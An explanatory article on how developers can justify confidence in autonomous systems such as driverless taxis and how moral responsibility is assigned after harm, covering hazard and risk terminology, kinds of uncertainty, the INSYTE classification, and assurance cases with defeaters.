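# Confidence in autonomous systems: uncertainty about behaviour, safety assurance and moral responsibility

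## Two questions about a machine that cannot be fully predicted

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions in the world without moment-to-moment human direction. Examples include driverless cars and some trains and factory robots. Developers have to decide when to release such machines, but they can rarely foresee everything the machines will do. Safety engineers therefore study how confident a developer can justifiably be, before release, that a system is acceptably safe. Confidence here means a degree of belief that a safety claim is true, and it is justified when the evidence and reasoning support that degree. Moral philosophers study the related question of what a person must have known, or ought to have known, before others can fairly blame her for a harm.

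### A collision at dusk

Suppose a company releases a fleet of driverless taxis in one city. It has tested them extensively in simulation, on closed tracks and on the city's streets, with good results. All the cars run the same software, which the company trained before release. Some months later, at dusk, a lorry with a polished metal body is standing at the kerb. A pedestrian crosses the road behind it, and a taxi strikes and badly injures her. The company's engineers had listed dusk, reflective surfaces and people stepping out from behind large vehicles as separate difficulties, but nobody had listed the three in combination.

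The case is invented but plausible. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reported in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that clothing which makes pedestrians conspicuous to human drivers may hide them from automatic emergency braking. These braking systems assist human drivers rather than replace them. The institute credits them with cutting pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, so a system can prevent many collisions and still fail in circumstances that few people would guess from their own eyesight.

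An engineer will ask whether the taxi company's confidence was justified when it released the cars. That depends on what evidence the company had and what more it could reasonably have gathered. The collision alone does not settle the question, because a large enough fleet will eventually have a serious collision even if the company had excellent evidence that such collisions would be very rare, and a reckless company may go for months without one.

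The moral question is whether anyone is to blame. It might be the engineer who drew up the list of conditions, the manager who signed the release, an official who approved the vehicle, or no one. The outcome does little to answer this question either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion she had no reason to expect. She clearly caused it, but it is doubtful that she deserves blame.

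### Harm, hazard and risk

Engineers use several everyday words more narrowly than the public does. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) propose concise terminology for "safety" and "risk" to help make the rules for automated vehicles more concrete. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

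The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong when they are, and how far anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the taxis meet a person crossing behind a reflective lorry at dusk once in every million kilometres, that the software fails to register one such person in ten, and that in half of those failures neither the car nor the pedestrian manages to avoid a collision. The fleet will then hit one person in this way for every twenty million kilometres it drives. An engineer who has the situation on her list can try to estimate each figure and reduce at least one of them. If the situation is missing from her list, the taxis will still hit people at that rate, but the calculated risk will leave those collisions out.

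No product is free of risk. The risk that remains after engineers have taken protective measures is called *residual risk*. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends partly on the current values of society. They also warn that members of the public often take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it properly means protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm.

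These two statements can lead to different conclusions in the taxi case. If safety is freedom from intolerable risk, and the unlisted risk was high enough, the taxis were unsafe from the first day, whatever anyone believed. If "safe" means protected from recognized hazards, the taxis may have been safe on release, because nobody had yet recognized this one. On its own, the second reading would favour a developer who didn't look for hazards, but ISO/IEC also expect a search for them, including "reasonably foreseeable" situations and events. Whether the lorry at dusk was reasonably foreseeable therefore matters a good deal, as much for assigning blame as for auditing the engineering.

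### Learned components and operating conditions

Autonomous systems are hard to predict partly because of how developers now build them. In conventional control software, engineers write rules. One rule might make a car brake whenever an object lies in its path within a given distance, and an engineer can read the rule and work out what the car will do. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) explains that in machine learning, developers instead expose a computer system to data that provide experience of a task, and nobody directly defines the objectives. To build a pedestrian detector, a company might collect many labelled images and run a procedure that adjusts the detector's numerical settings until its outputs match the labels. The finished detector contains no written rule for what a person looks like. It must still classify scenes that were not among the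 training images, and an engineer cannot simply read off how it will classify a pedestrian whose outline merges with a reflection.

Autonomy alone need not cause this problem. McDermid and colleagues point to the Docklands Light Railway in London, an autonomous system with a good safety record. Physical barriers restrict people's access to its tracks, and a signalling system controls the movement of its trains. City streets lack such controls, so developers of driverless cars specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, users) in which they intend a system to operate. Suppose the taxi company's domain includes the city's main streets, by day and by night, in dry weather and light rain. The collision then happened inside that domain, and the company cannot reply that the taxi was operating in conditions it was not designed for.

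A description of this sort mostly lists conditions one at a time, but on the street they occur in combination. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations. McDermid and colleagues accept that in complex settings developers can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario. Developers then also have the problem of showing that they have considered enough scenarios.

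### Responsibility before and after a harm

*Prospective responsibility* is a duty to bring something about or prevent it, and it often comes with a role. *Retrospective responsibility* is accountability for something that has happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a ship's captain, who is responsible for the ship's safety. If it is wrecked, others will therefore hold him responsible, usually because they think he might have prevented the wreck by taking his duty more seriously. In the taxi company, the engineer in charge of hazard analysis had a prospective responsibility to look for dangerous combinations. Whether she bears retrospective responsibility for the injury depends a great deal on how well she looked for them.

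Blame is also different from a duty to make amends. A customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop may owe the owner something for it, even though she could hardly have avoided the accident and nobody would blame her. Similarly, under strict liability, a court can hold a person accountable for certain harms even if she could not have prevented them. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) observes that moral and legal responsibility overlap most in criminal cases, where a lack of moral fault tends to protect the defendant. In civil cases there can be liability without fault, so the injured pedestrian might have a sound claim for compensation against the taxi company even if no individual there did anything wrong. A court's award would not show that anyone was to blame, nor would a failed prosecution show that everyone had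 behaved well.

Philosophers usually recognize two conditions for retrospective moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats them as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The *control condition* requires that a person had enough control over an action to be responsible for it. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail does not meet this condition. The *epistemic condition* requires that a person knew, or should have known, enough about the action and its consequences. A manager who approves a release after colleagues have skilfully hidden a bad test result from her probably does not meet it.

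### How conventional engineering joined the two questions

For most machines, one process has long served both to justify confidence before use and to trace fault after a failure. Engineers first define the system's boundary and describe its parts, functions and connections to other systems. They then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, identifying ways the system could behave dangerously and classifying the risk of each. They use the results to derive safety functions, which require higher integrity where the risk is greater. Finally, they test the system's behaviour against the safety requirements.

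For a lift door, for example, the engineers define the system as the door, its motor, a sensor and a controller. They see that the door could close on someone's arm, so they require it to reverse when it meets more than a certain resistance, and they test whether it does. If the remaining risk is not tolerable, ISO/IEC tell them to reduce it further, preferably by changing the design, otherwise by adding guards, and only as a last resort by giving information to users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions.

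When a manufacturer makes many copies of a system, as with cars and aircraft, an authority usually grants *type approval*. It examines the first copy and, provided that the manufacturing process is effective, assumes that later copies will behave the same way. One thorough examination can then support confidence in the entire fleet.

The paperwork from this process helps anyone who must assign blame. If the thousandth lift door crushes a hand, an investigator can check whether the engineers identified the hazard, whether they set a requirement for it and tested against it, and whether this door matched the approved type. A failure at any of these points can be traced to a task that somebody had. If there was no failure, the injury may have come from the residual risk that the engineers and the authority accepted, or from later tampering that the engineers could not reasonably have foreseen.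 Overlooking a hazard does not automatically excuse the engineers. Porter and colleagues argue that, so long as a system's behaviour is understandable in principle, it is reasonable to expect the person whose job is to analyse the system to understand it.

Both uses of the process become less secure with the driverless taxi. All the cars run the same software, so the thousandth will presumably respond to a given scene much as the first would have. But that gives little assurance about driving behind a reflective lorry at dusk if nobody tested the first car in those conditions. The investigator's task is also harder. She finds that this combination is missing from the hazard analysis. With a lift door, she might well have concluded that someone had been careless, but any hazard analysis for the taxi would have omitted some combinations, so she has to ask whether a competent engineer would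 have omitted this one.

In a 2018 analysis, Porter and colleagues, who work at the University of York and two engineering companies, set out to find where engineers and users have less control over autonomous systems, and more uncertainty about them, than they had with earlier machines. They wanted the results to inform discussions of how far designers and engineers are, and should be, morally responsible for what a system does, and of how to evaluate confidence in it. In their closing remarks, they treat tracing a failure back to faults in design, engineering or use as a matter of retrospective responsibility, and determining confidence in order to assure future safety as a matter of prospective responsibility. Their central claim is that autonomy weakens both engineers' control over what a system can do and their understanding of how it does it, which would make both tasks harder. They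 count such understanding as a kind of control. Most philosophers keep the control and epistemic conditions distinct, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* list several who make knowledge a component of control.

In 2018 Porter, Habli and their co-authors wrote that no established safety engineering frameworks existed for autonomous systems, but this is no longer true. Porter and Habli have since written *The Safety of Autonomy* with McDermid and others. It describes methods for assuring both whole autonomous systems and their learned parts, and treats autonomy as a reason to supplement established methods rather than abandon them. McDermid and colleagues concede, however, that their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a developer needs.

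Vehicle approval has also changed. Because automated driving systems are so complex, the European Union's type-approval rules, available on EUR-Lex, supplement performance tests with documents in which the manufacturer must show that its system is free from unreasonable safety risks. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and will have to monitor and report how their vehicles perform after release. According to an official meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on these measures and a *safety case* (the full documented justification that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting) than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The benchmark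 is a competent and careful human driver, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, and an authority reviews the manufacturer's case that its system meets this benchmark.

The part of the package that governs type approval is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and there is a six-month period for objections before the regulation counts as adopted. Once it applies, a company like the one in the example will have to persuade an authority that its confidence is justified, and a list of passed tests will not be enough.

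## Kinds of uncertainty about how a system will behave

Before release, the taxi company was unsure about many things, only some of which further testing could have settled. Engineers commonly distinguish between *aleatoric* and *epistemic uncertainty*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the world, so more study of the same situation does not remove it. Further evidence can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Some engineers add *ontological uncertainty*, which concerns possibilities that nobody has listed.

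### Chance, ignorance and unlisted possibilities

A pedestrian at the kerb may step out in front of an approaching taxi or wait. The taxi company can watch thousands of people at kerbs and learn what share of them step out, but it still won't know what this pedestrian will do. This uncertainty is aleatoric. If a parked van hides the kerb, someone either is or isn't already standing there, but the taxi lacks the information to tell which. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis on driving software, classes hidden objects and sun glare as epistemic for this reason.

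The company can also be ignorant about its own product. Suppose it does list the reflective lorry at dusk and wants to know how often the software misses a person crossing behind it. If the software misses one person in ten staged trials, or a hundred in a thousand, the estimated miss rate is one in ten either way, but the estimate from a thousand trials is much more precise. The extra trials reduce the company's epistemic uncertainty about the rate, though it still cannot tell whether the software will miss the next person.

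In the actual story, the company had no estimate of this rate because the combination was not on its list. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, illustrate such a case with an imaginary universe of two planets. An astronomer could calculate the orbits from Newton's laws or record how often each planet appears in each region of space. More observations would improve her figures. But if a third planet disturbs the orbits, both models fail because neither includes it.

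Their example also shows that the line between chance and ignorance depends partly on the model. The planets follow fixed laws, but an astronomer who records only frequencies has to treat their position at any instant as a matter of chance. Likewise, the pedestrian's next step becomes easier to predict if the software takes account of which way she is looking, or of the bus pulling up across the road. Usage also varies. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a convention that ties aleatoric uncertainty to the physical limits of sensors, such as noise and resolution, although a better camera could reduce these.

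*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that the two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to tell apart and that the distinction is helpful but not crucial, because engineers can express both as probabilities and use them to estimate risk. That seems right for situations on the list, but engineers have no probabilities for unlisted ones. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) use Frank Knight's 1921 classification, which separates decisions where the consequences are known, decisions where only their probabilities are known, and decisions where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. They think safety assurance should establish the probabilities whenever certainty is impossible. A developer facing an unlisted possibility is worse off than in any of Knight's cases, because she does not know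 all the possible outcomes.

The remedies differ too. Overlapping sensors can compensate for a known weakness in one of them, and a narrower operational design domain avoids some difficulties. Gansch and Adee doubt that built-in tolerance, such as overlapping sensors, helps much against possibilities nobody has listed, because engineers can build in only what they know. They expect observing systems after release to help more. The taxi company might therefore first learn about the lorry at dusk from a near miss or from the collision.

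It is debatable whether the lorry at dusk was an unlisted possibility. Gansch and Adee admit that the boundary is blurred, and suggest asking whether the model was inaccurate or simply wrong, and how surprised people were. The company had listed all three ingredients. If its engineers also knew that they had not checked them in combination, they could have named this gap in their knowledge, and it would be misleading to claim complete ignorance.

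### Unpredictable, unreliable and opaque

Someone who complains that a driverless car is unpredictable may mean that nobody can say what it will do on a given occasion, that it fails too often, or that nobody understands how it works. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

Unpredictability, opacity and unreliability are different properties. A fair die is unpredictable on any single throw, although we understand how it works and can expect about a thousand sixes in six thousand throws. A drug that reduces fever in almost every patient by an unknown mechanism is opaque, but it is reliable, and a doctor can predict with some confidence that it will help her next patient. A watch that loses ten minutes a day because of a worn part is unreliable, even though its owner understands the fault and can predict how wrong the watch will be at noon tomorrow.

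A machine can be fully documented and still be hard to predict. One example is a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. An engineer can write down its equations of motion completely, and they contain no element of chance. But when it swings widely its motion is chaotic, so small errors in measuring its starting position grow roughly exponentially. If the error grows tenfold every second, an error of a thousandth of a degree becomes a whole degree after three seconds. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three seconds. Whether the pendulum is also unreliable depends on its purpose, since it would keep time badly as a clock but work well as a museum exhibit.

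The taxi's pedestrian detector is opaque like the drug, even though the company has all its settings on file, and like the pendulum, its output may change sharply when the input hardly changes. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, illustrate this with a detector that puts the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

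Reliability matters most for estimating risk. The company does not have to foresee what each taxi will do on each trip if it has good grounds to believe that serious failures are rare enough. Opacity matters because it limits how far one can generalise from a good record to new conditions. If the trials enrolled only adults, a doctor who does not know how the drug works has little reason to assume that it is safe for children. The taxi company is in much the same position if it wants to extend its service to snowy weather.

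### From the street to the safety case

Burton and Herd trace uncertainty through three stages. The environment is too complex for anyone to model completely. The system observes it through sensors with limited resolution and field of view. It then interprets these observations using algorithms, rules of thumb and learned models, all of which may have gaps.

The collision began with a rare combination of light, lorry and pedestrian. In the camera image, the pedestrian's outline merged with the reflections. The training images had included few or no scenes like this, and the detector classified her as part of the background. The software that plans the car's movements therefore had no detected pedestrian to brake for. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, point out that uncertainties can accumulate along such a chain and may lead to sudden changes in behaviour.

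The company, too, observes its taxis imperfectly. It relies on an *assurance argument*, the structured reasoning in a safety case that links evidence to a claim of safety. *Assurance uncertainty* is a lack of knowledge about whether that argument is complete and valid. Burton and Herd write that the doubt may concern the evidence, the reasoning, the claim itself, or whether the argument will remain valid over time. For instance, the company might wonder whether its test routes were typical of the city, or whether the growing number of electric scooters has made last year's tests out of date.

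Assurance uncertainty is different from the uncertainty that the software itself reports. A detector can give a probability of 99% that the road is clear when someone is standing in it. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception* therefore considers it crucial that a system's reported uncertainty match its true uncertainty. Assurance uncertainty can also be low when the detector's uncertainty is high. For example, a taxi may often slow down because its detector reports high uncertainty about an object, while the company has excellent evidence that slowing down in those situations is safe.

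### Intended behaviour that nobody can fully specify

Some uncertainty exists before anyone builds the system. Burton, Habli and their co-authors use the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its explicit specification covers. Everyone intends the taxi to drive safely and sensibly, but developers need a more definite specification. For example, the law may forbid crossing a solid line in the middle of the road, but human drivers cross it to get round an obstacle. If a car kept strictly to the rule, a driver behind who expected it to cross might hit it.

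Burton and colleagues give three causes of the gap: the unpredictability of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. They trace gaps in moral responsibility and legal liability to the same causes. The third cause is perhaps the least obvious. Nobody had to write a complete rule about obstacles for human drivers, because drivers could use their judgement when they came to an obstacle.

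Their medical example is AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 variables to assign each patient to one of 750 states, and recommends treatment that it predicts will lead towards states with better scores. Doctors have the broader aim of curing the patient. Some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the system may recommend more fluid when any doctor at the bedside could see that the patient has already had too much.

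Machine learning lets developers supply examples where they cannot supply rules. Burton and colleagues argue that this changes the difficulty rather than removing it, because developers must then demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. Developers can also narrow the gap by limiting what the system does. They might confine a vehicle to districts they have mapped in detail, or forbid it to overtake on the motorway, but these limits make it less useful.

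ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards of this sort, which can arise even when no component has broken. It distinguishes two kinds of insufficiency. A *specification insufficiency* is a flaw or omission in the description of what the vehicle should do. For example, if the taxi's requirements cover people who are standing or walking but omit people lying in the road, software that meets the requirements perfectly may still run someone over. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on the vehicle's technical ability to do what it should. This would be the problem if the requirements covered everyone in the road but low sun blinded the camera.

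The collision at dusk could involve both. The detector missed a pedestrian it was supposed to detect. But if the specification had also required the taxi to slow down beside any large vehicle that could hide somebody, a late detection would have mattered less.

An insufficiency may do no harm for months until it is exposed by circumstances that ISO 21448 calls *triggering conditions*. As Burton and McDermid explain, under the standard developers should keep searching for these conditions, deal with those they find by changing the design or restricting its use, and argue that any unknown ones are unlikely enough. They object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical threshold for "enough". They also argue that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems, and that engineers must also make systems resilient to unforeseen events.

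### Cars that keep learning

An authority that grants type approval examines an individual car (a *token*, in philosophical terms) and draws a conclusion about the design that the cars share (the *type*). This inference becomes weaker if the cars continue to learn after release. Suppose that two taxis adjust their own settings in response to what happens around them. One works for six months in a business district where people nearly always wait for the lights, and the other works near a school. The first taxi may end up braking later for people at the kerb than the second taxi or the car that the authority examined.

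If the first taxi is now sent to the school and hits a child, the investigator has to ask whether the car learned the wrong thing or the engineers designed it badly. The two are hard to separate, because a learning procedure that makes a car less cautious after six quiet months is arguably a bad design. She would need a copy of the settings at release and a record of each later change, with the data that led to it. She could then put a new car with the original settings through the same experience. If it became equally careless, she would suspect the procedure. If it did not, something peculiar to the first taxi, such as a misaligned camera, may have spoiled its data, although she could still ask why the engineers had not included a check for bad data. The distinction matters because a design error affects the entire fleet, while a learning error may affect only one car.

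Burton and colleagues note that systems which adapt in use can introduce risks that designers could not have foreseen. Current road-vehicle safety standards do not recommend *online learning* (learning that continues in service), and many deployed fleets change by central update instead. A company collects data from its cars, retrains and tests the software, and sends the same new version to every vehicle. This keeps the tokens alike, but each update in effect creates a new type. Evidence about the old version supports confidence in the new one only if the company can show that the changes do not undermine that evidence.

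### Eight dimensions of an autonomous system

People often describe autonomous systems by a single level, which mainly reflects how little they depend on a human operator. In *INSYTE*, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) argue that a single number leaves out too much. They propose classifying systems on eight dimensions, each from 0 to 5, which allows almost 1.7 million combinations. Their worked examples include an emergency braking component and a component that handles road junctions. The table compares their levels for these two components with levels for the invented taxi. The taxi's levels are a matter of judgement, based on the assumptions that it has no driver and that remote staff help when a car sends an alert.

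| Dimension | What a high level means | Emergency braking | Junctions | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Developers gave few explicit rules for reaching the goal | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Adaptiveness | The system copes with uncertainty and change in use | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Breadth of functionality | It performs many types of task | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Depth of functionality | Its tasks have many complex steps | 2 | 5 | 5 |
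| Environmental diversity | Its surroundings contain many kinds of thing, which interact | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Environmental dynamism | Its surroundings change often, quickly or greatly | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Independence from intervention | It seldom needs human help | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Independence from oversight | It seldom needs human monitoring | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The taxi gets 3 for underspecification because its developers trained it largely on labelled data. It scores below 5 for adaptiveness because a 5 requires learning from unforeseen events during operation, and the taxi changes only when the company updates it. For oversight, level 2 fits a system that people check in exceptional circumstances, usually after it prompts them.

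The last two rows are the most informative. Porter, Calinescu and their co-authors gave the junction component almost no independence because its surroundings were too complex for it to work reliably without frequent help. The taxi has to handle the same junctions with nobody at the wheel. The Docklands Light Railway also runs without drivers, but it would rate much lower than the taxi for diversity and dynamism because of its barriers and signalling. A single scale of independence from the operator would not show this difference.

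Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the classification on systems that included two robotaxis, and fifteen thought it could be useful in their work. They were judging its ease of use and usefulness, so their answers do not show that systems with higher levels cause more accidents. Porter and her co-authors warn that a higher level is not necessarily better, and suggest choosing the higher of two adjacent levels when in doubt, to avoid underestimating risk. The classification's two environmental dimensions cover only the surroundings that a system can perceive or detect, a limitation that bears directly on the collision at dusk. An object that the taxi's sensors cannot register will not raise the taxi's level on either dimension, even if the taxi is likely to hit it.

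## How an assurance argument justifies confidence

Before releasing its taxis, the company has to explain why its tests and analyses justify confidence in them. Regulators did not always ask for such an explanation. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) recounts that early rules grew out of accident investigations. Regulators wrote down practices that would have prevented past accidents, and developers documented that they had followed them. This works well against familiar failures but does not help anticipate new ones. Later guidelines focus more on what developers must achieve. DO-178C, which covers software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not explicitly explain why meeting them is enough.

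A safety case has to supply that reason. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), Kelly described a marked shift in Europe towards requiring developers and operators to argue that their systems are acceptably safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* (2020) that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain now need a safety case before approval. They add that proponents have defended this requirement with theory and plausible common-sense arguments.

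### An argument for the pedestrian detector

An assurance argument consists of claims, evidence and the reasoning steps that connect them. The claim "The taxi is acceptably safe for pedestrians" is too vague to test, so the company's engineers might replace it with the top claim in the table below and divide that into three subclaims. Each step has a *sideclaim*, a statement of what must be true for the step to hold.

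| Claim | Support | Sideclaim |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** throughout its operational design domain, the taxi detects people in its path in time to avoid them, with failures rarer than an agreed limit | Subclaims A, B and C | A, B and C cover every way in which the taxi could fail to detect and avoid someone |
| **A:** the requirements state correctly how early the software must detect a person at each speed | Braking measurements and calculations | The measurements include the worn tyres and wet roads that the taxis will meet |
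| **B:** the detector meets these requirements throughout the domain | Labelled street recordings and closed-track trials | The tests cover all the relevant conditions, singly and in combination |
| **C:** the planning software responds correctly when the detector reports a person | Simulations and closed-track trials | The simulated car brakes and steers like the real one |

The collision exposed a false sideclaim. The test results for B may all have been accurate, but they did not cover a person crossing behind a reflective lorry at dusk.

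Engineers usually draw such an argument as a diagram. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a notation from the consultancy Adelard, the top claim is followed by a box containing the reasoning step, then the subclaims, then the evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, has much the same layout but calls claims "goals", reasoning steps "strategies" and evidence "solutions". It also has boxes for context, such as the list of driving conditions. Rushby finds that CAE puts more stress on the written justification for each step and GSN on the structure of the whole argument. He criticises both for not defining exactly what some elements mean, including assumptions, so two engineers could read the same diagram differently.

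In current practice, the subclaims in a step often support the parent claim strongly without guaranteeing it. In *Assurance 2.0*, their proposal for more rigorous safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every step to be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and the sideclaim are true. If the taxi engineers had argued only that good results at dusk, near reflective surfaces and around large vehicles strongly suggest good results everywhere, they would not have had to mention combinations of these conditions. A deductive step would have forced them to write down their assumption about combinations and look for evidence to support it.

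It would not have made the assumption true, though. In a later paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) suggest that engineers might support a sideclaim about hazards with evidence that they diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Such evidence shows that they searched well, which may be a good reason to think the list of hazards is complete for a lift door, but is a much weaker reason for a city street.

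Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what the evidence measures from what the argument needs. Their example is the US Army Air Force's effort to decide where to add armour to its planes in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. This comparison was misleading because all the data came from planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald inferred that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, and advised putting armour where there were no holes. The taxi company's recordings could mislead it in a similar way. If a pedestrian's outline merges with a reflection, the detector and the person labelling the images may both overlook her, and the miss will then be left out of the detector's score.

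### Arguing that the argument deserves belief

Test results can also mislead because testers may run the wrong version of the software, depart from the procedure or misjudge the results. Engineers often address these problems in the same document as the hazards. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon object that such documents tend to be long and rambling, with weaknesses that readers easily miss. They propose writing two linked arguments. The *safety argument* covers only how the system's design and behaviour control each hazard, and the *confidence argument* gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

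For the taxi, the claim that the detector finds pedestrians at dusk belongs in the safety argument. The claim that two people independently checked the labels belongs in the confidence argument, because checking labels makes the test score more credible but does not itself stop the car from hitting anyone.

Hawkins and colleagues link the safety argument and the confidence argument at marked points called *assurance claim points*. An engineer can attach one to a reasoning step, an item of context or a piece of evidence. At each point, the engineer should use the confidence argument to give a sceptical reader grounds for believing the assertion in the safety argument, identify the gaps in knowledge, and explain why the remaining gaps are tolerable. A gap may be tolerable because evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or because a false assertion would only slightly weaken the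 rest of the safety argument.

The worked example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The safety argument relies on a design document, which the word processor might have corrupted. The engineers reply that nobody has reported such faults, and that tests of the finished pump would reveal a discrepancy. They respond similarly to the worry that patients might tamper with the pump, saying that there are no reports of it and that the pump's internal checks would very probably detect it.

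The lack of tests combining dusk, a lorry and a pedestrian is harder to justify, because the company has little reason to think that such tests would go well, and if they went badly, subclaim B would be false. Hawkins and his co-authors list four ways to deal with such a gap. The company could change the design, for instance by adding a separate sensor, or limit operation, perhaps by keeping the taxis away from loading bays at dusk. It could also add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or strengthen the confidence argument by extending its tests.

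They also warn that several lines of argument may share a weakness. If the engineers planned the taxi's simulations, track trials and street tests from one list of conditions, all three will omit any combination missing from that list, so they provide less independent support than they appear to.

A sideclaim can also become false after release, as the streets change. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, observe that much existing guidance concentrates on safety cases that developers write at design time. They propose marking points where engineers must explain why the argument remains valid in service.

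### Raising and resolving doubts

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, distinguish three kinds:

- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim. A recording of a taxi driving straight at an undetected pedestrian would rebut subclaim B.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks a premise. If many of the labels are wrong, the reported test score is wrong too.
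- An *undercutting* defeater leaves the premises alone but shows that the claim may be false even if they are true. The absence of reflective lorries from the test routes is an example.

Goodenough and his colleagues gain confidence in a claim by finding reasons to doubt it and eliminating them, an approach they trace to Francis Bacon. Engineers call this *eliminative argumentation*. The result is expressed as a count. If reviewers raise twelve doubts about the safety of a detector and the engineers resolve nine, the result is "nine out of twelve", which does not mean there is a 75% probability that the detector is safe.

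The count is a useful record of unfinished work but a poor measure of confidence. It gives a doubt about the font in a test report the same weight as a doubt about lorries. An engineer could split one easy doubt into five, resolve them all and report that thirteen out of sixteen doubts were resolved. The collision could also have happened with all twelve doubts resolved, if no reviewer had thought of the lorry. Goodenough and colleagues concede that nobody will identify all potential defeaters, just as hazard analysis is unlikely to find every hazard.

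Engineers also disagree about whether resolving a doubt should add any confidence. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe one view that resolving a doubt only restores the confidence held before it was raised, and another that the extra work justifies some additional confidence. The second view seems right when the investigation could easily have confirmed the doubt. For example, the company learns something if it stages a hundred crossings behind a polished lorry at dusk and the detector finds the pedestrian every time, but not if an engineer just writes "considered unlikely" beside the doubt.

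### Indefeasible justification

Engineers could keep raising doubts forever, so they need a reason to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby say the argument should be *indefeasible*, meaning that developers have considered and countered the credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

In their method, a reviewer who suspects a problem attaches a defeater, which is a recorded doubt, to the relevant part of the argument. The affected claim counts as unsupported until somebody investigates. If the doubt proves correct, the engineers must revise the argument and possibly the car, unless the flaw is minor enough to accept. If it proves mistaken, they can keep it on file with the refutation for later reviewers who have the same doubt.

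If a subclaim is false, its parent claim is unsupported but may still be true. Even if the detector misses people behind lorries, the taxi may be safe for some other reason, such as a rule that it must pass large vehicles very slowly.

Some doubts will remain. Bloomfield and Rushby allow developers to accept a doubt if the associated risk is low enough, but also require them to consider all the remaining doubts together. For example, if an automated check of the software leaves questions for people to settle, ten might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

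It is less clear how anyone can know that an argument has become indefeasible. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2020 that indefeasibility is lost when there may be doubts the developers do not know about. Taken literally, this would rule out any safety case for a city street. The 2024 wording requires only confidence that no decisive doubt remains. The taxi company could have had that confidence on the day of release and been mistaken, in which case the collision would show that its argument had been defeasible all along. Indefeasibility is therefore a sensible goal for developers, but their belief that they have reached it is only as reliable as their search for doubts.

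### Near-complete understanding and learned components

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are, how developers have eliminated or mitigated them, and how one can be sure that they did all this correctly. This is partly because testing alone cannot feasibly establish the very low failure rates that critical systems need. Engineers therefore need good grounds for confidence before testing begins, which this understanding can provide.

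Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly about conventional systems, such as aircraft flight control and nuclear power generation, and leave machine learning to other papers. If their requirement applied separately to every component, the taxi's detector would fail it, because the detector is opaque even to the company that trained it. However, most of the requirement concerns hazards and how developers control them, which the company might understand well even if it understands the detector poorly.

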